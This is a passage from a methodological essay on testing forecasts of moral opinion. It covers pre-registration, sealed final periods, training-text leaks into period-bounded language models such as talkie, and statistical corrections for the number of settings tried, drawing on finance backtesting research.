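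| Sample and data | Fix the period, transformations and treatment of outliers in advance | Keep awkward surveys, such as the one from 2021 |
| Cross-validation | Don't repair a model after it fails and retest it on the same data; include trading costs | Carries over except for trading costs |
| Model dynamics | Expect relationships to change; don't keep adjusting a model in use; expect rivals to copy it | Trends can turn, but copying a forecast doesn't use up a moral trend as it can a market opportunity |
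| Complexity | Prefer simple models that people can interpret | Few separate periods can support only a few adjustable parameters |
| Research culture | Reward good research over good results; supervise delegated work | Give the tester the same credit if the method loses |

The first category matters because a false pattern can pass a test on later data. Arnott and colleagues describe a strategy, found by searching thousands of letter combinations, that bought American shares with S as the third letter of their stock-market symbol and bet against those with U. It earned nearly 6% a year and did even better in 1989–2015 than in 1963–1988, the period used to develop it.

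A stated reason gives weaker protection in a moral backtest, because a designer who knows that slavery ended can easily build a theory that predicts it. Arnott and colleagues warn that researchers might have told the opposite story if the data had shown the opposite. The plan should therefore use the theory to make a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as which of two little-studied questions will change faster.

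The rule about samples seems too strict for moral opinion. Under this rule, a model fails if it works on data from 1970 onwards but not on data from 1960 onwards. But short windows sometimes gave better forecasts in Rossi and Inoue's exchange-rate tests. A tester who expects the same of moral opinion can use a short window, but the plan has to specify either its length or a rule for choosing the length from data before each cutoff.

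### Keeping the real data out of sight

A designer needs data to write and debug the code, but every run on the real series reveals something about the results. Shuffling the outcomes avoids this problem. In the trial by Hofman and colleagues, the students received the survey data in advance with the outcome columns shuffled. They could see how many answers were missing and how each variable was distributed, but not which habits were associated with depression.

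To check a method for look-ahead leaks, the tester can run it on scrambled series, made by shuffling the changes between surveys in a series of moral positions and giving each change a random sign. For example, the invented series 20, 24, 30, 41, 47 has changes of 4, 6, 11 and 6. One scrambled version has changes of −6, 11, 4 and −6, which gives 20, 14, 25, 29, 23. The steps are still of realistic size, but a rise is always as likely as an equal fall, whatever has happened so far, so no legitimate forecast can beat the no-change baseline on average. A method that beats it over many scrambled series probably has a leak, for instance because the code smooths the whole series before splitting it at the cutoff.

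Entirely synthetic series can reveal a failure to detect a known trend. If opinion in such a series rises by 5 points a decade with almost no noise, a trend-following method that fails to beat a no-change forecast must contain an error.

It also helps if a separate person holds the real data. The designer submits finished code, and the data holder runs it, records the date and returns only the scores named in the plan. Organisers of machine-learning competitions do something similar when they publish training data but keep the test outcomes secret. Arnott and colleagues note that research assistants have an incentive to produce results that please their supervisor, so the data holder should preferably not work for the designer.

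The data holder can also disguise data that the designer needs to see. Van den Akker and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the outcome or having another person relabel the groups. For opinion data, the data holder could remove the question wording and report approval for a random half of the questions and disapproval for the rest, so that the designer can't tell which direction is liberal. But some methods need the wording, including any based on Strimling and colleagues' theory about which arguments support an opinion. A language model might also recognise a famous question from its percentages alone.

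### Can a plan for known data be trusted?

The most serious objection is that nobody can verify that a tester wrote the plan before seeing results. A tester could run the method twenty times, write a plan around the best result and deposit it the next morning. Students in the trial by Hofman and colleagues raised similar worries, and one suggested an automatic, time-stamped log of everything researchers do with the data.

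Logged access works well when the data holder has the only copy, as with newly coded sermons, but poorly for the General Social Survey, which anyone can download. The log covers only one system and can't rule out a private copy elsewhere. The template by van den Akker and colleagues relies partly on its signed statement, on the view that few researchers would lie outright. That seems reasonable, but it means a plan for public data protects better against self-deception than against fraud. A true forecast, such as the one Strimling and colleagues made, gives stronger protection.

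Another objection is that a fixed plan prevents researchers from learning as they go. One student in the trial had planned to fill gaps in the data with the average answer, later decided the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan. Willroth and Atherton (2024) accept that departing from a plan is sometimes necessary or even preferable, but note that there is no standard way to report it. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 519 researchers. According to the summary in *Mapping Open Science*, a slight majority accepted departures that authors clearly report and justify.

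A tester can keep this flexibility by dividing the paper into two parts. The confirmatory part contains the planned analysis, and the exploratory part contains everything else, including the student's better way of filling gaps. If the tester finds a mistake in the plan before seeing any scores, they can correct it with a dated amendment and the analysis remains confirmatory. If they find it after seeing the scores, they should still report the original analysis and put the corrected version in the exploratory part.

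This answers the objection only in part, since researchers often fail to disclose their changes. Exploratory findings are also harder to test on new data here than in psychology, where a researcher can recruit new participants within weeks. A tester who finds in 2026 that a different coding improves ten-year forecasts may have to wait until 2036 for a new test in the same country. Surveys from other countries offer some fresh data, but moral opinion often moves in the same direction in several countries at once.

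## Holding back a final period

A written plan fixes the rules of a test, but a designer can still adjust a method until it fits every date in the record. Holding back a final period guards against this, because the tester uses that period only once, to score the finished method.

### How to seal, freeze and score

The tester uses a rule to set the start of the final period before any development begins. A tester who picks the date after seeing scores has the same freedom that raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 15% in Hansen and Timmermann's simulations.

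The final period should be at least as long as the main horizon. The sample plan in the previous section compromises on this by sealing only the surveys from 2021 onwards. That allows two ten-year forecasts on the same-sex relations question, from 2012 to 2022 and from 2014 to 2024. The second forecast uses data only up to 2014, but the designer has already tuned the method on the 2016 and 2018 surveys, so four of the ten years are not new. A clean test of that forecast requires sealing every survey after 2014, which leaves nine cutoffs for development instead of eleven, and one ten-year forecast per question for the final test.

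Once development is over, the designer freezes the method by depositing the code and every setting. For a language model, this includes a copy of the exact version, because a company can change a model without changing its name. A trial run of the whole procedure on scrambled data can catch crashes that would otherwise force a second run on the real data. The data holder then scores the method once against every baseline, and the tester publishes the result whatever it is.

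After publishing the score, the designer can refit the method on the whole record, including the sealed years, and use it to forecast the future. The refitted version has no score of its own until new data arrive.

### What a second look costs

Suppose a method gets a skill ratio of 0.9 against drift on the final period. The designer adds damping, runs the test again and gets 1.2. The second score isn't independent evidence, because the designer changed the method in response to the first and might have kept changing it until the ratio passed 1. The designer has now used the final period for development, even if the method was never trained on it.

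Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an extreme case with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by chance, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than 50% of the time on new examples. The simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. This classifier was right more than 63% of the time on the held-out examples, even though the analyst had used them only to check individual attributes.

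Their remedy is a reusable holdout. The analyst can do anything with the training data, but can query the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout. Each query asks for the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of forecasts in which a method beats its baseline. The program has a threshold T and a budget B, and handles each query as follows:

1. It computes the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
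2. It compares the gap between the two averages with T, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two are close.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out average plus random noise, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points and one version of a method beats drift in 64% of development forecasts and 62% of sealed ones. The program will probably return 64%. If another version beats drift in 75% of development forecasts and 58% of sealed ones, the program returns the sealed figure with noise added, something like 59%, and the budget falls. The noise keeps the analyst from reconstructing the sealed data from many answers. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their simulation with Thresholdout, the overfitting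 essentially disappeared.

The program needs far more data than a fixed set of queries does. Suppose a tester wants 20 answers, all within 10 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. If the tester fixes the queries in advance, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires about 330 independent observations. If each query can depend on earlier answers and the budget is two, the theorem in Dwork and colleagues requires about 2.3 million. That requirement is very conservative, and the simulation worked with 10,000 examples under looser settings. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of misleading queries the program can handle also grows at most with the square of the number of held-out observations. A survey question with three or four separate decades of data provides far too few observations for any of these methods. The theorem also assumes independent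 observations from a distribution that never changes, and data on moral opinion don't fit that assumption.

A simpler result from the same work makes no assumption about the distribution. If the answers from earlier looks can be written in k bits, they can have come out in at most 2ᵏ ways. The chance of a false positive on the next test is then at most

2ᵏ · β

where β is the chance for a method chosen without those answers. A data holder who replies only "pass" or "fail" gives away one bit per look. A test with a 5% false-positive rate can therefore have a rate of up to 10% after one look and up to 40% after three. If the data holder returns the skill ratio to two decimal places, there are about 200 possible answers between 0 and 2, and a single look removes any useful guarantee. A tester who has to look again should ask for a pass or fail and report having done so.

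### Leaks through the designer and through training text

Holding back a final period works best when nobody knows what happened in it. This is hard to achieve in moral history because the natural choice is the last century, which everyone knows about and which a modern language model's training text describes at length.

A look-ahead leak through the designer can affect any method, even a straight-line forecast, because someone who knows the outcome chooses the questions and the form of the forecast. A leak through training text affects only methods that use a language model, and it can happen even if the designer knows no history. Locking away the data file keeps the designer from tuning the method to the sealed scores, but it doesn't remove what a language model has already learned from books and articles about the sealed years.

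Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't reliably work. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites experiments by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which models recalled economic figures from their training period even when told to respect an earlier date. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), such instructions fail because language models can't reliably judge whether their own knowledge dates from before the cutoff. It proposes splitting the explanation for each prediction into separate claims, dating each claim, and generating the prediction again without those from after the cutoff. This should catch a model that cites a later court ruling, but it may miss one that uses later knowledge to predict growing acceptance and supports the prediction only with arguments from 1990.

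### Models trained only on old text

A more thorough solution is to leave later text out of the training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. Gallup began polling in 1935, so modern opinion surveys all came after this model's cutoff.

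One such model gives only one cutoff, so a walk-forward test needs several models with different cutoffs, such as the versions of Ranke-4B, whose cutoffs fall between 1913 and 1946. The tester also needs a starting point for the no-change baseline, which is difficult to establish because there are no comparable surveys from 1930.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used talkie to study people's beliefs about the past. They randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern model. Participants talked to their model and predicted how it would judge various practices. Before and after this exercise, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

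At first, both groups rated the past above the present. In the talkie group, the average rating for people 100 years ago then fell from 5.49 to 4.66, and the past's 0.80-point lead disappeared. In the other group, the lead shrank only from 0.61 to 0.54. The preregistered experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows that talking to such a model can change how people see the past, at least for a few minutes. It did not test whether talkie can predict later moral opinion.

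Its twelve moral questions may be a poor set for a moral backtest, because some were selected using results from the latest surveys. The questions came from two pools, one with about 420 candidate wordings, including many old Gallup questions, and one drawn from the General Social Survey. To build the second pool, Yakura and colleagues ranked the survey's questions by how much agreement had changed between the first and latest surveys, then kept the one with the largest change in each subject category.

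They next removed questions that depended on later events, asked about facts, or made no sense to readers in either period. They chose twelve of the 41 that remained, eight based on Gallup questions and four from the General Social Survey. The subjects include married women's paid work, contraception, spanking, interracial marriage and same-sex relations. Talkie and GPT-5.5 give opposing answers to ten of the twelve.

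Yakura and colleagues warn that the set is a sample of contested positions "rather than a neutral sample of moral topics". That suits an experiment comparing two periods, but in a backtest it would unfairly disadvantage the no-change baseline, and "always more liberal" would do very well. Using only ChronoCulture's strongly shifted questions would have the same effect. In both cases, the designer's knowledge of later changes leaks into the test through the choice of questions, which training a model on old text can't prevent.

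The researchers also had to choose how to word the questions. Talkie interpreted "for a woman to end a pregnancy" as childbirth, so they added the word "deliberately". That change is sensible, but the plan for a backtest should specify who may make such changes and whether that person can see the scores.

Yakura and colleagues also compared talkie's verdicts on the eight Gallup-based questions with the majority opinion in the oldest available polls, and five matched. Tossing a coin would produce at least five matches 36% of the time, so this is weak evidence that talkie reflects the opinions of its period. Some opinions may also have changed since talkie's period, because the polls date from the mid-1930s to 1969.

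### How later text gets into old corpora

Some information from after Talkie's cutoff leaked into its training text. Levine and colleagues filtered the text for anachronisms, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter version could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from misdated documents or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Text-recognition software based on modern language models can also insert them when transcribing a page.

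Modern attitudes can also enter when developers train a model to hold conversations. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's answers, then trained talkie on selected conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that feedback from a modern model makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. For a moral backtest, this may matter more than stray facts, because the grader could favour modern moral attitudes. Yakura and colleagues write in one appendix that their version of talkie was trained to follow instructions and in another that it wasn't, so it's unclear how far such training affected their results.

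Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep later knowledge out of both the training text and the conversational examples. They trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913 after removing library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits. For conversational training, they accepted only answers made from words in a historical source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A modern model still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, which human reviewers then checked for later knowledge.

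To test the cutoff, they collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how surprising a description of each was to the model:

bits per byte = −ln P(text) / (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

The surprise value of a description is higher when the model assigns it a lower probability, P. For models trained on old text, the values were higher for events after their cutoffs. The values for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed fairly flat across the centuries.

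Passing this test doesn't rule out leaks. Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on talkie with nearly 5,000 events, and the model's average surprise rose for events after 1930 even though it could give details of the post-war order. A few leaked facts hardly affect an average over thousands of events. Luo and colleagues therefore also prepared 1,744 direct questions to check whether a model can recall particular events, and they concede that it is still difficult to remove every leak from a scanned historical corpus.

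Neither kind of test looks for moral attitudes. An editor's introduction to a slave narrative can convey a modern view of slavery without mentioning any event after 1913. A tester who uses a period-bounded model should search its training text for such introductions. Comparing results from the versions with and without conversational training also helps, since a large gap would suggest that modern feedback had affected the forecasts.

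### Forecasting surveys that nobody has seen

The future is the cleanest final period because designers can't remember it and no training text describes it. A tester can publicly register forecasts and scoring rules for a coming survey, then score the forecasts when the results come out. The forecasts have to be public before anyone outside the survey organisation sees the results, but they can be registered after the interviews. Strimling and colleagues met that condition with their predictions for 2020.

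Anyone who registers forecasts before the 2026 General Social Survey results appear can use those results as a sealed final period. The survey's online questionnaire was open to invited households in July 2026 (NORC, 2026), and in late August the newest data file listed in NORC's *Terms and Conditions* still ended in 2024. The World Values Survey scheduled its eighth wave for 2024 to 2026, so a tester who wants to use it should check country by country whether any results are already out.

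Skill is hard to detect in a forecast from 2024 to 2026 because the horizon is only two years. If 2,000 people answer a question in each survey and about 55% approve, sampling error gives the measured change a 95% margin of about ±3 percentage points, and many real two-year changes are smaller than that. A tester can learn more from the same registration by depositing forecasts for every second year from 2026 to 2036 and scoring each one when the survey results are released. For a language model, this requires keeping the original version without internet access, because an updated model may have learned the answers.

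The registration also has to specify which data release counts and how the tester will handle changes in how NORC collects the data. NORC advises users to consider how experiments and the method of data collection in 2024 may have affected the estimates, and it has since issued revised files. A tester with several prediction methods should register all of them together. Otherwise, they could register twenty separately and draw attention only to the one that performed best.

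### What happened to investment strategies on new data

Finance has more experience of new data because investors keep records of how strategies performed after publication or launch. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 variables that researchers had reported as predictors of differences in share returns. Returns based on these variables were 26% lower after the original sample ended and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining and attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

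Strategies that banks were selling lost more of their backtested performance. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) compared backtests with live results for 215 strategies from investment banks and found a median fall of 73% in the Sharpe ratio. The median ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live use, according to LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*. The live records were also short, averaging 4.6 years against 10.7 years of backtest, according to Math Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). Banks have a reason to launch the strategies with the best backtests, and this selection would produce a large fall, although markets may also have changed after the launch.

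These percentages can't serve as a standard discount for moral backtests. Publishing a forecast of moral opinion probably doesn't cancel the trend, so the first 26% is the more relevant part of McLean and Pontiff's result. The larger fall among the banks' products is a reason for caution about methods that their designers chose and promoted.

### When splitting the data is a waste

Several economists doubt that holding back past data is worthwhile. Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian argued in 2004 that researchers can mine out-of-sample tests just as they can mine full-sample tests, and that full-sample tests are often better at detecting real predictability. Francis Diebold argued in 2015 that the test he had developed with Roberto Mariano was meant for comparing forecasts, and that researchers comparing models would usually do better to use all their data.

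Keisuke Hirano and Jonathan Wright studied forecasters who use held-out data to choose which predictors to include. The usual ways of splitting the sample often led to poor forecasts, which improved when the forecasters averaged over many resampled versions of the data. Hirano and Wright criticize using held-out data to choose a model, whereas a sealed final period is for checking a model the designer has already chosen.

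The loss of information is serious in a moral backtest. On the same-sex relations question, sealing the last of the four separate decades leaves three for development and one for the final test. If a method with no skill has an even chance of beating the baseline in any decade, a single win is very weak evidence of skill. Such a method's chance of winning every sealed decade falls below 5% only when there are five of them (1/32, or about 3%), which would require fifty years of sealed data. One sealed decade can still reveal that a method is badly overfitted.

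Splitting the data does not prevent data mining when the designer can see the held-out data, as with any public survey, or when a tester keeps rerunning the final test. If the tester has a complete log of trials, it makes more sense to use all the data and correct for the number of settings tried.

The objection is much weaker when someone else controls the only copy of the final period's data and allows one run, since no amount of searching on the earlier years can fit noise in years the tester hasn't seen. This matters most when the tester kept no complete log of trials and so can't reliably correct for their number. With newly coded sermons covering three centuries, sealing the last fifty years would make sense. The General Social Survey's past years are already published, so I would use all of them for development and register forecasts for 2026 and beyond.

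## Correcting for the number of settings tried

A tester who uses all the past years for development has no unused data left to check the best score, which is partly a product of trying many settings. Statistical corrections can adjust for this, but only if the tester knows how many settings were tried.

### Counting the settings

ProgressGym's record covers nine centuries. If a method needs at least two of them for training, the cutoff can fall after any century from the 14th to the 20th. The earliest of these seven cutoffs leaves seven centuries to predict, the next leaves six, and the last leaves one. That makes 7 + 6 + … + 1 = 28 combinations of cutoff and horizon, or 84 settings with three baselines.

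Suppose a method has no skill and the tester runs a separate test at the 5% level for each of the 28 combinations. If the tests were independent, there would be a 76% chance (1 − 0.95²⁸) that at least one succeeded by luck.

The true figure is lower because the tests overlap. The record contains only seven century-to-century changes after the 14th century, and each combination covers one or more consecutive changes. An unusually large change in the 18th century therefore affects every combination that includes it. If a method always predicts a rise and the values follow a random walk with normally distributed steps, the seven one-century tests are independent and alone give a 30% chance of a lucky success. The other 21 tests use sums of the same seven changes, so they raise that chance by less than 21 independent tests would. The true figure therefore lies between 30% and 76%.

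The effective number of trials is the number of independent tests that would carry the same risk:

N_eff = ln(1 − P) / ln(0.95)

Here P is the chance of at least one lucky success at the 5% level. The tester can estimate P by simulating histories in which the method has no skill. In this example, N_eff lies between 7 and 28.

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, by Bailey and colleagues, suggests a shortcut for estimating the number of independent trials. It uses principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in a set of series. Here it could find at most seven patterns, because all 28 changes are built from seven. Seven is slightly too low, because the longer horizons add some chances of a lucky result.

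Whether the three baselines add to the count depends on the claim. If the tester will announce success when the method beats any one of them, each baseline is another chance to succeed. If the method has to beat all three at the same cutoff and horizon, the tester doesn't need to correct for the number of baselines. A method that is no better than drift has at most a 5% chance of passing the drift test, so its chance of beating all three is also at most 5%, however easily it beats the other two. The number of settings to correct for then falls from 84 to 28.

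### How good the luckiest trial looks

Bailey and colleagues also give an approximation for the best result among N independent trials without skill. If each trial's score is normally distributed around zero, the expected maximum, in standard errors, is

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ)·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

where Z⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant) and e is about 2.718.

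| Independent trials | Chance of at least one success at 5% | Expected best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 1.4 |
| 28 | 76% | 2.0 |
| 84 | 99% | 2.5 |
| 128 | 99.9% | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 3.3 |

A single one-sided test at the 5% level requires a score of 1.64 standard errors, but the best of 28 useless trials scores about 2 on average. If the method's average advantage over the baseline has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the best of 28 such trials shows an advantage of about 6 points on average. Seven yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use survey weights or whether to count "sometimes wrong" as approval, are enough to produce 128 trials.

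A longer record makes lucky results smaller. Bailey and colleagues calculate that 45 independent versions of an investment strategy are enough to produce, on average, a worthless one with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 in a five-year backtest. With two years of data, seven versions are enough. The same calculation works for a moral backtest if separate periods replace years and the Sharpe ratio becomes the method's average advantage divided by the standard deviation of that advantage between periods. The number of periods at which the luckiest trial is expected to reach a ratio r is

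(E[max] / r)²

For 28 trials and a ratio of 0.5, this comes to about 17 periods, or 170 years of ten-year forecasts. Bailey and colleagues treat this length as necessary but not sufficient.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of trials. With 28 trials, a result needs a p-value of at most 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. The correction is valid however the trials overlap, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But it is much too strict when the trials are nearly copies of each other.

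Sture Holm published an improvement on Bonferroni's correction in 1979. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. If a method's p-values at four horizons are 0.004, 0.013, 0.020 and 0.030, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125 for all of them, and only 0.004 passes. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, and all four pass. Holm's method makes no difference to a tester who wants to report only the best trial, because its first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's.

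Both methods apply unchanged to moral backtests, provided each p-value is correct before the adjustment. A p-value calculated without accounting for the overlap between ten-year forecasts is too small, and multiplying it by 28 doesn't correct for the overlap.

A correction can also be expressed as a reduction in a method's measured advantage, in percentage points. *Backtesting*, an article on investment research, calls this a haircut. The tester adjusts the p-value for the number of tests, works out what advantage would have given the adjusted p-value in a single test, and reports that smaller advantage. Suppose a method beats drift by 6 points with a standard error of 2, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0027. After a Bonferroni correction for seven trials, the advantage shrinks to 4.7 points. For 28 trials it is 3.6, and for 84 it is 2.4. The article warns against the common practice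 of halving every Sharpe ratio, and cutting every advantage by the same percentage would be equally arbitrary here.

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false success. The alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false successes among all the successes claimed. López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, advise against using the false discovery rate in finance, because investors usually see only the single best strategy. The same reasoning applies to a tester who reports only the best setting. But someone who wants to list which of 200 survey questions a method can predict may reasonably accept that 5% of the list is wrong.

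### Resampling all the trials together

Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, takes the correlation between trials from the data. For each trial, the tester records the method's advantage at every date, meaning the baseline's error minus the method's. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Average each trial's advantages and note the largest average.
2. Draw dates at random with replacement, in blocks of neighbouring dates, and use the same draw for every trial.
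3. Recompute each trial's average, subtract its original average, and note the largest difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest difference is at least as big as the largest original average.

Subtracting each trial's original average from its resampled results creates artificial histories in which no trial has an advantage. Resampling the same dates for every trial preserves the correlation between trials, so a hundred near-copies count as little more than one trial.

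Adding many poor trials to the reality check can raise the p-value of a good one, because the procedure treats them as if they were as good as the baseline. Peter Reinhard Hansen's 2005 version divides each trial's average by its standard error, so that erratic trials don't dominate, and keeps trials that did clearly worse than the baseline from affecting the comparison. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's stepwise version, also from 2005, identifies which trials beat the baseline. The tester accepts every trial that exceeds the critical value, recalculates that value for the rest, and repeats until no more pass.

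In a moral backtest, the procedure requires errors on a common scale and trials that all predict the same dates. It therefore suits a search over baselines, ways of coding answers or versions of a method, but not a search over cutoffs, because the evaluation periods then overlap only in part, as Hansen and Timmermann point out. Their test based on the smallest p-value handles that case.

Resampling also needs many dates. On the same-sex relations question, a block should contain at least five of the thirteen ten-year forecasts, since neighbouring forecasts share most of their decade. That leaves fewer than three separate blocks. With seven one-century forecasts, the reality check can give a badly misleading p-value. Suppose the tester ran one trial, and its advantage averages 3 points and ranges from 2 to 4. No resampled average can differ from 3 by more than 1 point, so the p-value is zero.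 But if each forecast were equally likely to favour either side, independently of the others, all seven would favour the trial once in 128 tries.

Flipping signs is a safer procedure for short records. At each date, the tester either keeps every trial's advantage or reverses them all. The tester then averages each trial's advantages across the dates and takes the largest average. Seven dates allow 128 patterns of flips, and the p-value is the share of patterns whose largest average is at least as big as the observed one, so it can never be smaller than 1/128. The test assumes that, without skill, gains and losses of the same size are equally likely and independent between dates.

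### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, combine the expected maximum with a correction for unusual distributions. Applied to a moral backtest, the calculation starts with S, the method's average advantage divided by the standard deviation of that advantage between periods. The tester then computes the value that the best of K independent trials without skill would reach on average:

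S₀ = √V · E[max]

where V is the variance of S across the trials. The final figure is

DSR = Z[ (S − S₀)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃·S + (g₄ − 1)·S²/4) ]

Here Z is the standard normal distribution function, T is the number of periods, g₃ is the skewness of the advantages (how lopsided they are) and g₄ is their kurtosis (how prone they are to extremes). A normal distribution has g₃ = 0 and g₄ = 3. The result is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 0.95.

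Suppose a method has S = 1.2 over seven centuries and its advantages look normally distributed. If the tester ran one trial, S₀ is zero and the formula gives 0.99, a clear success. If the method was the best of 28 independent trials whose S values varied only by chance (V = 1/7), S₀ is 0.77 and the formula gives 0.79. The method would then need the same S over 13 separate periods to pass.

López de Prado and Lewis point out that V and K can't come from the winning trial alone, since they describe the research process. The tester needs a score from every trial, including the failures. To estimate K, they group the trials with a clustering algorithm:

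1. Compute the correlation ρ between each pair of trials and turn it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).
2. Compare each trial's whole list of distances with every other trial's list, which reduces the influence of any one badly estimated correlation.
3. Sort the trials into different numbers of groups and score each sorting by how much closer trials are to their own group than to the nearest other group.
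4. Use the number of groups in the best sorting as K.

Trials in a moral backtest probably form groups, for example by horizon. But correlations from seven dates are too noisy for clustering, because two unrelated trials will typically show a correlation of around 0.4 or −0.4. Skewness and kurtosis are even harder to estimate from seven numbers. The formula also relies on a normal approximation for long series, so its output for ProgressGym would only look precise. I would use it on monthly or weekly measures of opinion, not on data with one point per century.

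### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another approach measures how often a search picks a winner that then disappoints. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, propose combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, which doesn't require a model of the data. The documentation for fynance's *pbo*, a software function that carries it out, describes these steps:

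1. Divide the periods into an even number of equal blocks.
2. Take one half of the blocks as the selection half and the rest as the checking half.
3. Find the trial with the best score in the selection half.
4. Rank that trial among all N trials in the checking half and divide its rank by N + 1. A result r near 1 is good.
5. Compute the logit, λ = ln(r/(1 − r)), which is negative if the trial ranks below the middle.
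6. Repeat for every way of choosing half the blocks.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which λ is zero or negative. If the settings selected by the search did well only by luck, this probability should be around one half. *fynance* uses 16 blocks by default, which gives 12,870 splits.

The table gives invented errors for three versions of a method over four decades.

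| Version | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Four decades can be split into a selection half and a checking half in six ways. If the tester selects on the 1980s and 1990s, version A wins but comes last in the later decades, so r = 1/4 and λ = −1.1. If the tester selects on the 2000s and 2010s, version B wins but comes last in the earlier decades, which gives the same r and λ. In the other four splits, B comes first in both halves, so r = 3/4 and λ = 1.1. Because λ is negative in two of the six splits, the estimated probability of overfitting is 2/6, or 33%.

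*Backtesting and Validation*, a course text, recommends rejecting a backtest if its estimated probability of overfitting exceeds 5%. With six splits, the only possible estimate below 5% is zero. ProgressGym's seven one-century forecasts can't be divided into equal halves. Dropping one allows 20 splits, all of which reuse the same six forecasts.

A more serious problem is that this procedure compares trials with each other and not with a fixed standard. Suppose a tester includes different baselines among the trials, and opinion kept rising, so the skill ratio is always higher against no change than against drift. Trials that use the no-change baseline will then rank highest in every selection half and every checking half. The estimated probability of overfitting will be zero, although the tester has only found the baseline that is easiest to beat. The procedure should therefore compare versions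 of a method against one fixed baseline. The tester should also remove forecasts that span the border between blocks, because they put the same events in both halves.

### What seven forecasts can prove

If a method has an even chance of getting the direction of change right in each of seven one-century forecasts, the probability that it gets all seven right is 1/2⁷ = 0.0078. A Bonferroni correction for trying seven settings lowers the threshold to 0.05/7 = 0.0071, so even a perfect record fails. Bonferroni is a little too strict, but seven independent settings would still produce at least one perfect record 5.3% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. Sign-flipping might bring the figure just below 5% if the seven settings were close copies of each other, but it could hardly do so for 28 varied settings.

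Bailey and colleagues describe an old fraud that works in the same way. A manager emails a market forecast to many investors, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month the manager drops those who received the wrong forecast and splits the rest again. If the manager starts with 128 people, one of them will have received seven correct forecasts in a row after seven months.

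In practice the limit is tighter, because a single mistake raises the p-value to 8/128, or 6.25%, which is too high even before any correction. A method that is right 80% of the time gets all seven right only 21% of the time. A test that uses the size of the errors, such as a t-test, can give smaller p-values, but only by assuming a normal distribution, which we can't confirm from seven numbers.

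The same-sex relations question covers only four separate decades, so the smallest possible p-value for a ten-year direction test is 1/16, or 6.25%, and no such test can reach the 5% level. Shorter horizons help somewhat. The years from 1982 to 2024 contain ten separate four-year periods, and a perfect record over all ten would survive a correction for 51 trials, but it would be evidence only about four-year forecasts.

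Adding independent records helps much more than using a more sophisticated correction. The table shows how many directions a method must predict correctly to pass a one-sided test at 5% after a Bonferroni correction, assuming that each additional record supplies seven more independent forecasts.

| Trials | One record (7 forecasts) | Two records (14) | Three records (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
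| 7 | Impossible | 12 | 17 |
| 28 | Impossible | 13 | 18 |
| 84 | Impossible | 14 | 19 |

With three independent records, a method could make three mistakes and its result could still be significant after correcting for 28 trials. Such records are hard to find. Qiu and colleagues would like to add texts from more cultures, but countries that trade, fight and read each other's books don't have independent moral histories.

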